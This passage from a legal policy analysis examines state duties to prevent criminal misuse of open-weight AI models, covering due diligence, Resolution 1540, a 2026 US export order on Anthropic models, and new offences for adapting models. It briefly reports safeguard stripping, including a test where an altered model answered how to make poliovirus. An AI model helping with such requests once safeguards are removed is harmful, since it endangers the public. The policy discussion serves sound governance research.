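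D is slightly better placed to help. Once C reports a particular altered copy, D knows about it and can have it removed, though other copies will survive. The site's download records may be more useful to C, because they could connect a network address to the attacker. If D ignored a request to preserve them, C would have a stronger complaint than if D had only allowed the site to host a lawful model.

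A planned epidemic would shift more of the responsibility to B. A might receive no warning until people fell ill, so the release decision could be any government's last chance to act. The harm would also be far worse, and the *Alabama* arbitrators said diligence should be in proportion to the risk.

### Harm a state should have foreseen

Coco and Dias, who also described a patchwork of duties for cyberspace, make much the same argument for AI in *‘Handle with Care’* (2024), a chapter they wrote in 2021. They apply three duties that matter here.

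The first is the Corfu Channel duty, which C could invoke against A. They think even a state with little capacity must acquire at least minimal government machinery to meet it.

The second is the "no-harm" duty from environmental law. Coco and Dias say that a state must keep up with changes in technology, and that a risk alone can trigger the duty, including a small risk of disaster. This would help C against B, because C would not have to show that B knew about the attacker.

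The third comes from human rights law. If a state can protect people from private users of AI only by regulating the technology and holding wrongdoers to account, it must do both.

The argument about A is persuasive, since a break-in is the same kind of act whether or not a model wrote the code. The argument about B is weaker, partly because Coco and Dias were mostly worried about systems that malfunction. In one of their examples, a state lets companies use facial recognition on foreign ethnic groups that the software has not learned to recognise. They say the state should have foreseen the harm because AI is known to fail in unfamiliar conditions. That reasoning does not work for misuse, where the model does what the attacker wants.

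They also rely on the International Law Commission's articles on cross-border harm, which cover only physical uses of territory that have physical effects elsewhere. They acknowledge this limit but reply that states have sometimes counted other losses, such as anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people. Those examples still mostly involve a physical danger, so they are closer to the case of a hospital that had to turn patients away than to one that lost only a copy of its records.

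At one point, Coco and Dias write that states are "liable for any use of AI in their territory" that causes significant harm abroad. Taken literally, this would make A a guarantor of everyone's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with their own view that due diligence does not demand the impossible.

Their list of practical measures is more useful. It includes assessments of what third parties might foreseeably do with a system, independent audits, laws in place before any authorisation to sell it, and criminal investigations after harm. For an open-weight model, B would have to make the assessment before release. They also recommend continued oversight and shutdown mechanisms, but these do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

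The Geneva Conventions of 1949 give states a firmer duty, to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Roscini argues in *Military AI and Common Article 1* that this includes regulating private developers of military AI and assessing the risks before allowing them to export it. But the duty concerns armed conflict, so it would not cover a criminal who attacks a hospital in peacetime.

### Precaution and the right to life

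The precautionary principle offers an answer if B argues that it need not act until the danger is proved. Under this principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the principle in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, although their subject is human extinction caused by AI, not criminal misuse.

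They argue that this has become a general principle of international law. Their best support is a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which made precaution part of due diligence. The chamber held that the duty applies where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

Coco and Dias then turn to the right to life. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, but they require states to protect people from private threats to their lives. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In cases like Corfu Channel, by contrast, Coco and Dias think there is no breach until harm occurs. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities, and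 the Inter-American Court has said that a state can be responsible for environmental damage that starts on its territory and harms people abroad.

Together, these rulings could oblige B to regulate the release of a model before anyone had misused it, if the model might help someone make a pathogen. C would want this most, but several steps in the argument can be disputed.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that precaution is general international law. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as such. They would also like developers to have to prove that their models are safe, but the International Court of Justice refused in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. On a milder reading, precaution allows states to regulate but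 does not require them to. That would protect B from some trade complaints if it restricted a release, but C could not rely on precaution to complain if B did not restrict it.

The right to life does not depend on precaution, so it gives C a better argument. Hacking with open-weight models is already happening, so C does not need a principle for dealing with scientific doubt about it. But the rulings on harm abroad mostly concern pollution from an identifiable place, and a model's developer is several steps removed from a patient in C. For threats to particular people, the European court has required a "real and immediate risk" that the authorities knew or should have known about, and B would rarely have known of one.

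Critics of precaution add that restricting a general tool gives up definite benefits to avoid speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair reply when the danger is an engineered epidemic, but it does much less to justify restrictions aimed at ordinary extortion.

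They leave others to decide what the regulation should require. Even if a court accepted their whole argument, B might meet its duty with a fairly undemanding licensing scheme.

### Duties carried out through cloud companies

Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, focuses on how a state would carry out its duty. Luo proposes regulating the companies that rent out computing power, since they can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. The proposal is meant for hostile acts, such as influence campaigns and cyberattacks, that are too minor or too hard to attribute to fall under the main rules on intervention and force.

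Any duty under international law would fall on the state, not the companies, and the state would meet it by making rules for them. It would require more of a company if the harm was severe or likely, the risk was known, or the company had a lot of control over the machines and influence over the customer. The rules could require identity checks, record-keeping, reports of defined high-risk activity and, in some cases, suspension of a customer.

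This is attractive because a cloud company's home state can have knowledge and capacity at the same time, which B never does. If C reports that an attack is coming from rented machines, that state can have the company suspend the customer within hours and preserve the records. The state need not have foreseen any misuse when the model was released.

This does not affect the attacker in the hospital example, who owned the machine. Even with rented machines, the high-risk activity that a company should report is hard to define, because a criminal using a finished model may look much like a law firm using the same one. Luo rightly calls the central claim "modest", since it shows how a state could meet a duty without proving that the state has one.

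### What governments have done so far

No settled state practice supports these arguments, and a new rule of customary law would need it. Governments mostly let companies publish open-weight models. The United States and Britain, either of which could easily be B or D, also doubt that due diligence binds states in cyberspace.

Supporters can reply, citing Corfu Channel, that a general duty does not need new state practice for every new tool. This argument works well for A, whose duty to act on a warning is much the same whether or not the attacker used a model. It is weaker for B, because a duty to stop a company publishing a lawful, general-purpose model would be a new kind of obligation, and governments have given little sign that they accept it.

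### Making a weapon with a model's help

Resolution 1540 avoids this problem for three kinds of weapon because it already binds every state. Its ban on private weapons activity applies whatever tools are used, so someone who uses a downloaded model to design a pathogen for an attack is trying to develop a biological weapon, just as if they had used a textbook. A country whose law does not forbid this is already in breach of the resolution.

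The required laws must also cover accomplices. Someone who strips a model's safeguards for a person they know is planning a nerve gas attack would probably count as an accomplice. A company that publishes a model for everybody probably would not, since criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know about the crime. States also decide when a crime begins, so a person who has only asked a model worrying questions may be guilty of an attempt in some countries but have committed no crime in others.

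The hospital attack is outside the resolution, even if patients die, because it involves no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

### Whether weights are "related materials"

The resolution also requires states to control "related materials", but it is doubtful that this duty applies to AI. The definition is limited to items on national control lists or covered by relevant treaties and arrangements. Model weights could otherwise fit the definition, since they are plausibly "technology" and those of a capable model could be used to help develop a weapon.

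Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that AI is generally not a listed item itself, but comes under control when it is closely enough connected to something that is. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, controls information "required" to develop, produce or use the items on its list. An engineer who wrote software to detect faults in equipment for making controlled materials might need a licence, even though the same techniques have innocent uses.

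A specialised model for handling a listed pathogen might be covered similarly. A general-purpose model is harder to include because almost none of its many uses strictly require it. Supplier groups also generally exempt information in the public domain, which would probably include weights that anyone can download, so the controls apply more easily to secret models than to public ones.

A national list could close some of this gap. The United States briefly had one that included weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's rule on the spread of AI added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The rule left out published weights, so open weights would not have counted as related materials even under this rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce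 it.

The next American attempt concerned access to two closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

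The government did not publish the order. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that officials were concerned about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation that lets it impose a licence requirement by notifying a company. An article in Lawfare explains that a letter giving such notice takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

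It was uncertain whether the department could do this. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, but Anthropic's customers received the model's answers, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether potential access to a model's outputs counts as a release of technology, and discusses listing the models themselves as an alternative. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also treats the point as unsettled.

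The department first let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, then withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the withdrawal followed a review of national security concerns. In July, the head of the department's export control agency told Congress that there had been no interagency review of the order and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

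The episode offers little support for treating weights as related materials, because a temporary letter to one company is not obviously a control list and the models were not open-weight. It also shows why export controls, which restrict access by nationality, are a poor substitute for a use pledge. If Anthropic had been able to tell its customers apart by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access and a French hospital would have lost it.

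### Whether to rewrite the resolution

Kim expects such problems. Export officials normally consider what an item can do, its destination, its stated purpose and the buyer's identity. Fine-tuning makes the stated purpose unreliable, since a buyer could turn civilian drone software into a system for finding military targets. The destination also matters less if people can email software or use it through a cloud service. That leaves the buyer's identity, but governments agree on few suspicious buyers apart from well-known terrorist groups. Kim fears that controls aimed at private persons would come to target rival states instead, and wants governments to agree on how to distinguish the two.

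Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening the resolution to cover AI expressly. Punzi points out that an autonomous system designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon already counts as a means of delivery. A model that only gives advice would not. Punzi also thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, because its provisions concern items meant specifically for weapons. That overlooks the definition of related materials, which includes items that "could be used" for weapons if a list or treaty covers them. AI models fall outside that definition because they are not listed.

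Punzi would go further and consider generative AI itself a possible weapon of mass destruction, partly because of propaganda and disinformation. Including this view in a binding resolution would be a mistake, because governments that used vague terrorism laws against journalists could also use a ban on persuasive text against them.

Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* is mainly about conventional weapons that use AI, such as drones that find their own targets, and sets aside AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini thinks either an amendment to Resolution 1540 or a separate resolution on emerging technologies could cover the AI-enabled weapons that Resolution 1540 omits.

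A separate resolution looks better for cyberattacks because it would not have to stretch definitions written for three other kinds of weapon. Nicolini's definition of an AI-enabled weapon includes AI-supported tools for breaking into computers, so a resolution using it could cover the attack on the hospital. But the definition also includes surveillance and battlefield software that many armies use, and security companies need some of the same intrusion tools for lawful testing. The drafters would therefore have to specify which private uses states should punish.

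## Governments write the first crimes of AI misuse, 2024 to 2026

Making nerve agents and breaking into hospital networks are already crimes in the United States, China, Britain and the EU, so a use pledge's duty to prohibit misuse would add little to those laws. It could add more at an earlier stage, when someone retrains a model, removes its safeguards or shares the altered copy.

Since 2024, a few governments have written offences for that stage. Most of them concern sexual images, and none deals specifically with hacking or pathogens.

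### Crimes whatever the tool

The main statutes on weapons and computer crime do not mention AI, and don't need to.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Attacks on computers | Supplying hacking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 U.S.C. 175 and 229: up to life in prison, or death if a chemical weapon kills | 18 U.S.C. 1030: up to 10 years for deliberate damage that impairs medical care, or life if the offender recklessly causes death | No general federal ban, though helping a known hacker is a crime |
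| United Kingdom | Biological Weapons Act 1974 and Chemical Weapons Act 1996: up to life | Computer Misuse Act 1990: up to 10 years, or life for the most dangerous attacks | Same Act: up to 2 years |
| European Union | Directive 2017/541 for terrorist purposes; national laws for the rest | Directive 2013/40: national maximums of at least 2 years for most attacks, and 5 for critical infrastructure | Same directive: a maximum of at least 2 years |
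| China | Criminal Law, Article 125: from 3 years to death for making, trading or storing dangerous pathogens and poisons | Articles 285 and 286: up to 7 years for taking data or control, and longer for the worst sabotage | Article 285: up to 7 years |

The law also punishes attempts, so an American who tries to grow a pathogen for an attack can be imprisoned for life even if no one falls ill. Courts have readily applied general laws to AI-assisted crime. For example, in October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man who had used AI chatbots to write a computer virus.

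Some of these laws also cover preparation. In Britain it is a crime to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending that someone use it for hacking, and an article can be a program or electronic data. The attacker in the hospital example would probably have committed this offence as soon as they retrained the model. Chinese law punishes anyone who supplies a program made specially for intrusion, or who supplies any program to a person they know is breaking into computers. American prosecutors have no equivalent law and would have to connect the altered model to a particular crime or conspiracy. A new offence of adapting models for hacking would therefore add more to American law than to British or Chinese law.

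### A model as contraband in Britain

British law has long banned indecent images of children, including AI-generated ones, but it did not ban the models that produce them. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an off-the-shelf model, train it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page linking to models made to depict 128 named victims.

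In April 2026, Parliament made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images (*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72*). A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which should cover a file of model weights. A person can be guilty without having made any images, and the maximum sentence is five years.

This law is rare in treating a model itself as contraband. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the owner meant to do with it. Someone caught with such a model must prove a defence, such as that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Hosting sites aren't liable if they didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they did. The offence in England and Wales also applies to British nationals and companies abroad.

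An ordinary image model should fall outside the offence even if someone could use it to produce abuse images, because nobody made or adapted it for that. The government has promised that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But the Act does not exempt developers as such, so a court would have to look at what a particular model was made for.

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* contains parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. It also extends an older ban on possessing child abuse manuals to cover guides on making the images. These provisions were not in force in late August 2026, so nobody could yet have faced prosecution under them.

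A second British offence has been in force since 29 June 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Possession alone is not an offence. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the defendant was thinking.

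Defendants can escape conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. That could be hard for someone who publishes weights to prove, because others can remove the publisher's safeguards. The Home Office gave police guidance on the offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

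### Texas fines and European bans

Texas chose civil penalties instead of prison in its AI act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bars developing or distributing one with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

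The hospital attacker would probably not violate either ban. They adapted a model to help with a crime they had already chosen, rather than building a system that encourages people to commit crimes. The "sole intent" test is also hard to meet, since a seller could point to another use for the model.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties then run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus a daily penalty if the violation continues. A developer is not liable just because another person uses its system in a prohibited way, which protects companies that publish open-weight models.

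Driscoll (2026) reports in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that Texas brought no cases under the act in its first six months. Driscoll points out that the state's older consumer protection law is easier to use because it does not require the same proof of intent. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, as Kite (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. The suit concerns how the company marketed its product's safety and protected young users, not criminal misuse of models.

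The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has added two bans to the AI Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The bans cover providers if such output is the system's intended purpose or is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". The second test is much wider than Britain's and might reach a general-purpose image model with poor safeguards.

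Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the bans cover using such a system as well as selling it. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. But these penalties are administrative, and the AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, so it does little to stop someone who generates such images at home.

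A separate EU directive, provisionally agreed in June 2026, would make it a crime to design, adapt or distribute AI systems intended to produce child abuse material (Eunews, 2026). The IWF (2026) expects this to become the minimum standard in every member state. WeProtect Global Alliance, which campaigns against child abuse online, expected formal adoption in the autumn, after which national parliaments would have to write the offences into their own laws.

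### China and the US Congress

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The law now has an article on AI that provides for research support, better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but it does not create any AI crime.

Two other Chinese rules affect private users more directly. Since September 2025, China has banned people from maliciously removing the labels that identify AI-generated content, or supplying tools for doing so. Since January 2026, under a revised law on minor offences, police can detain someone for up to 15 days for supplying programs designed specifically to break into computers, if this causes harm but does not amount to a crime. That law does not mention models, but it might apply to a person who shares a model retrained for hacking.

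The US Congress has concentrated on how people use AI output. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made fakes, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced that November would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. This is the simplest kind of AI offence, since the conduct is already criminal and only the sentence changes. It also adds the least to existing law, because a prosecutor must still prove the whole fraud as well as the use of AI.

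A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 went much further. It would ban importing AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Read broadly, the ban would cover an American student who downloaded a DeepSeek model.

### Resolution 1540's verbs applied to a model

The verbs in Resolution 1540's ban on private weapons activity apply very differently to a general-purpose AI model than to a copy that someone has adapted for crime.

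| Verb | A general-purpose model | A copy specially adapted for crime |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Covers every company or university that trains one | Covers whoever retrains it, and perhaps a security firm doing similar work |
| Acquire | Covers every download | Workable if the person must know what they are getting |
| Possess | Covers everyone who keeps a copy, even one they downloaded before the ban | Workable if the copy has no lawful use |
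| Transfer | Covers hosting sites and anyone who shares a file | Probably the most useful ban, since one supplier can equip many offenders |
| Use | Covers a doctor who summarises patients' notes | Mostly repeats existing crimes |

The ban on possession has the worst side effects. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Many of those were repeats, but the number of people with a copy of some capable model is probably in the millions. Suppose ten million people have one and a hundred of them are planning a serious crime. A ban would then criminalize about 100,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. The police could not pursue them all, and in some countries they would target the government's critics.

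Lawmakers faced a similar problem with biological weapons, because vaccine laboratories need dangerous pathogens. Britain's 1974 Act forbids people to hold a biological agent "of a type and in a quantity" that has no peaceful justification. A laboratory may need a small sample of anthrax, but hardly anyone needs a drum of it. This test doesn't work for model weights, because a doctor and a poisoner would hold identical files and each would need only one copy.

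Drafters could instead ban only models designed for crime. The EU's directive on computer attacks covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing them, as does the UN's cybercrime treaty. That test leaves out general-purpose models, since attacks are a tiny part of what people do with them. It might cover a copy that someone has retrained on hacking exercises and advertised on a criminal forum. The advertisement would be good evidence of the copy's purpose.

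It is hard to call a model's purpose primarily criminal when its owner has only removed its tendency to refuse, because the altered copy will help with a crime novel or a blunt question about drug doses as well as with an attack. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that in some cases the alteration takes only minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer would have worked. Sharing that model might well be legal under a test of primary purpose.

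Britain's ban on child abuse image generators avoids much of this difficulty because a generator's purpose is clear from its training material. No legitimate business trains a model on abuse images to make more of them. But a model trained on papers about viruses could belong to a vaccine researcher or to someone planning an epidemic.

### What prosecutors must prove about intent

The remaining option is to punish otherwise lawful conduct when a person does it for a criminal purpose. The United States has had a law of this kind on weapon-making instructions since 1999. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a person can go to prison for up to 20 years for teaching someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or for distributing information about it. Prosecutors must prove one of two things:

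- the person intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence; or
- the person gave it to someone they knew intended to use it that way.

A conviction under this law does not require an attack. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, received 30 months in prison after pleading guilty to distributing instructions for explosives. He had given some of them to an undercover FBI agent, and their conversation helped show the instructions' intended use.

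The law could plausibly apply to someone who publishes a retrained model and urges readers to make nerve gas with it, but no court appears to have decided whether model weights count as "information" about making a weapon. The law would not apply to a company that publishes a general-purpose model without intending any misuse or knowing who will misuse it.

Section 842(p) would also not cover the person who learns from the model, because it punishes teaching, and someone who questions a model on their own computer has taught nobody. Prosecutors would have to show an attempt to make the weapon, which usually requires a substantial step beyond asking questions. EU law is stricter because the 2017 terrorism directive requires member states to punish people who receive training for terrorism as well as those who provide it.

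Any offence based on intent requires evidence of what the person was thinking. That evidence can come from messages, notes, purchases or questions saved on a seized computer, but Smith revealed his intent by talking to another person. Someone who discusses their plans only with a model on their own computer leaves the police much less evidence. This is a drawback of intent-based offences, although the alternative is to punish people whose intentions were harmless.

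### Speech and research

Free speech is the most serious legal objection in the United States. The Justice Department advised Congress in 1997 that a ban on bomb-making instructions would have to require intent or knowledge to survive in court, which is why section 842(p) does. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the US Constitution protects computer source code as expression. It is less clear whether model weights deserve the same protection, since nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn an author's views.

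A ban on keeping a general-purpose model at home would also be hard to defend if the US Constitution can protect someone who keeps obscene AI-generated images of children there. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing such images against a man accused of making them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed against the dismissal, and the charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead.

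British law gives speech less protection, but British courts have still limited possession offences. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Parliament could not have meant the offence to cover information that many people use for everyday purposes merely because it might also help a terrorist. A general-purpose model looks like a good example of what the judges meant to exclude.

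Researchers complain that they often have to do what a criminal does in order to prevent the crime. In Britain, developers could not test whether their models would produce child abuse images, because generating one in a test would itself have been a crime, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. The 2026 Act therefore lets ministers authorise chosen organisations to carry out such tests.

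Authorisation suits large developers and established charities, but an independent researcher who finds a dangerous model may not have it. Texas is more generous because it protects defendants who discover a violation through adversarial testing. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers with hacking, but a later administration could withdraw that policy. A pledge that covered altered models would need a research exemption in the law itself, preferably one that does not depend on a minister's permission.

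Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal web publishing project, makes a broader case against restricting models in *Responsibility follows control*. If a fraudster builds a website with Drupal, the fraudster is responsible for it, not the people who wrote the software. Buytaert would likewise hold users responsible for deliberately misusing a model and let developers publish by default. He would have governments block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. His argument supports criminal laws on use, but those laws do little about the catastrophic cases he makes an exception for, because prosecution would come too late.

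### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

One objection to a ban is that serious criminals will get the models anyway. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy would ban only the open-weight models that fail a government safety assessment. Governments outlaw guns and child abuse images even though some people still obtain them, and MacCarthy thinks the public is safer as a result. Most users also need a hosting site to get a model or a cloud company to run it, and the US can regulate many of those companies.

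A law can be useful even if some people disobey it, but the two comparisons are less helpful than they look. Unlike a gun, which the police can take away, a model can be copied for almost nothing. MacCarthy also expects a ban to make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary companies and users, but these are not the people planning attacks. The ban's benefit would have to come from casual offenders who give up when a model becomes hard to find, and MacCarthy does not estimate how many would.

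Child abuse images are the closer comparison. The IWF found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, although they were already illegal in Britain and many other countries. This suggests that banning the images was not enough, which is a reason to act against the people who supply the adapted models. It doesn't prove the bans failed, because there might have been more images without them, and the charity can count only what it finds.

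MacCarthy's argument is therefore most convincing as a case for banning the transfer of specially adapted copies. Such a ban would burden few lawful users, and suppliers have to advertise or share files where the police might see them. It would not stop someone who can retrain a model without help from using it to attack a hospital.

Cooperation between governments also depends on what each country has made a crime and how long the maximum sentence is. Countries often refuse to extradite a suspect unless the conduct is a crime in both places, so a supplier of altered models could be safe from extradition in a country with no such offence. Under the UN's cybercrime treaty, the threshold for help with electronic evidence is a maximum sentence of four years. Britain's offence on child abuse image generators would meet it with a maximum of five years, but its offence on fake intimate images,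 with a maximum of three years, and Texas's fines would not.

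## The United States, China and the Security Council take up non-state misuse, 2025 to 2026

The United States and China already punish most of what a dangerous misuser would do, so a pledge between them would mainly add a promise to help each other's police. Such a promise would still matter, because American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the leading AI models. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In May, the American side said it wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November, that aim no longer appeared in the public accounts, and neither government had promised to outlaw or police any private use of AI.

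### Bessent's promise in Beijing

Official talks on AI had stalled two years earlier. The United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say this mismatch turned the discussion to politics and trade. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise about their own governments' conduct.

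Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He doubted that such talks would happen if China were ahead in AI. According to Reuters reporter David Lawder, Bessent also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world".

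The two governments' official accounts were much more modest. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but not AI. On 19 May a Chinese spokesperson confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to launch a "government-to-government dialogue on AI". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, does not mention non-state actors or a protocol. The evidence for the promise is therefore what one American minister told journalists, and nobody could hold China to it.

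### An access pledge from two countries that publish models

Taken literally, Bessent's statement described an access pledge. He presumably had criminals and terrorists in mind, but a government can't keep a file from criminals while everyone else is free to download it. For an open-weight model, the pledge could only mean not publishing the weights.

It makes more sense for the closed models Bessent was talking about, Mythos and the similar advances he expected from Google and OpenAI. Governments could reasonably promise to protect such models from theft and have companies check their customers. That would only delay the problem, though, because open-weight models have been catching up within months.

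Neither government showed any wish to stop companies from publishing weights. China's models are almost all open, and MacCarthy and Schonander say its developers want them widely embedded in technology at home and abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said open models had "geostrategic value" and promised to support them. An access pledge would also have burdened China more, because China would have had to give up its main way of reaching foreign users, while American companies could have kept selling access to their closed models.

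On 23 July, ministers from the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), including the United States and China, met in Chengdu, China. In the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), they acknowledged "the deliberate misuse of AI" as a risk and encouraged members to support open-source models "that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". APEC repeated the sentence on open-source models in a statement from a forum on AI the next day.

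The security condition could be useful, for instance if it led developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data. But the ministers did not define "strong security assurance", and encouraging something creates no duty to do it. Their most specific worry was online scams, and even on those they only asked members to share information and best practices. This would have been an odd statement for the two countries to support if Bessent's aim had been joint policy.

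### From non-state actors to human control

By September, the Americans were talking less about who has the models and more about how to respond to incidents. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him on "common threats" but not on non-state actors. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

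Xi then visited Washington, after which both governments announced an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

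Neither passage defines an incident, so the term could cover a private hacker's attack, a malfunctioning chatbot or a military system that fires by mistake. Neither government promises to investigate the other's reports, or even to reply to them. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. A week later, an Axios headline, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), still described the system as a future proposal, so the two sides may have agreed to have a channel before agreeing how it would work.

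The Shenzhen summit on 19 November moved further away from private misuse. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, a term that could cover almost any measure. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That extends the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, and both commitments cover only the two states' own conduct.

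Officials may still be discussing non-state actors in private, but a country whose hospital has been attacked can't rely on those talks because it hasn't seen the agenda.

The part of the Chinese account that most resembles a use pledge is Xi's statement that cooperation against drugs and against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go further. The statement isn't about AI, but online fraud is a crime that private people commit across borders with computers, and the two countries already work together on it. Adding AI-assisted hacking and extortion to that work might be easier than negotiating a separate AI agreement, because the police would not need to agree about open models.

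### What the experts proposed

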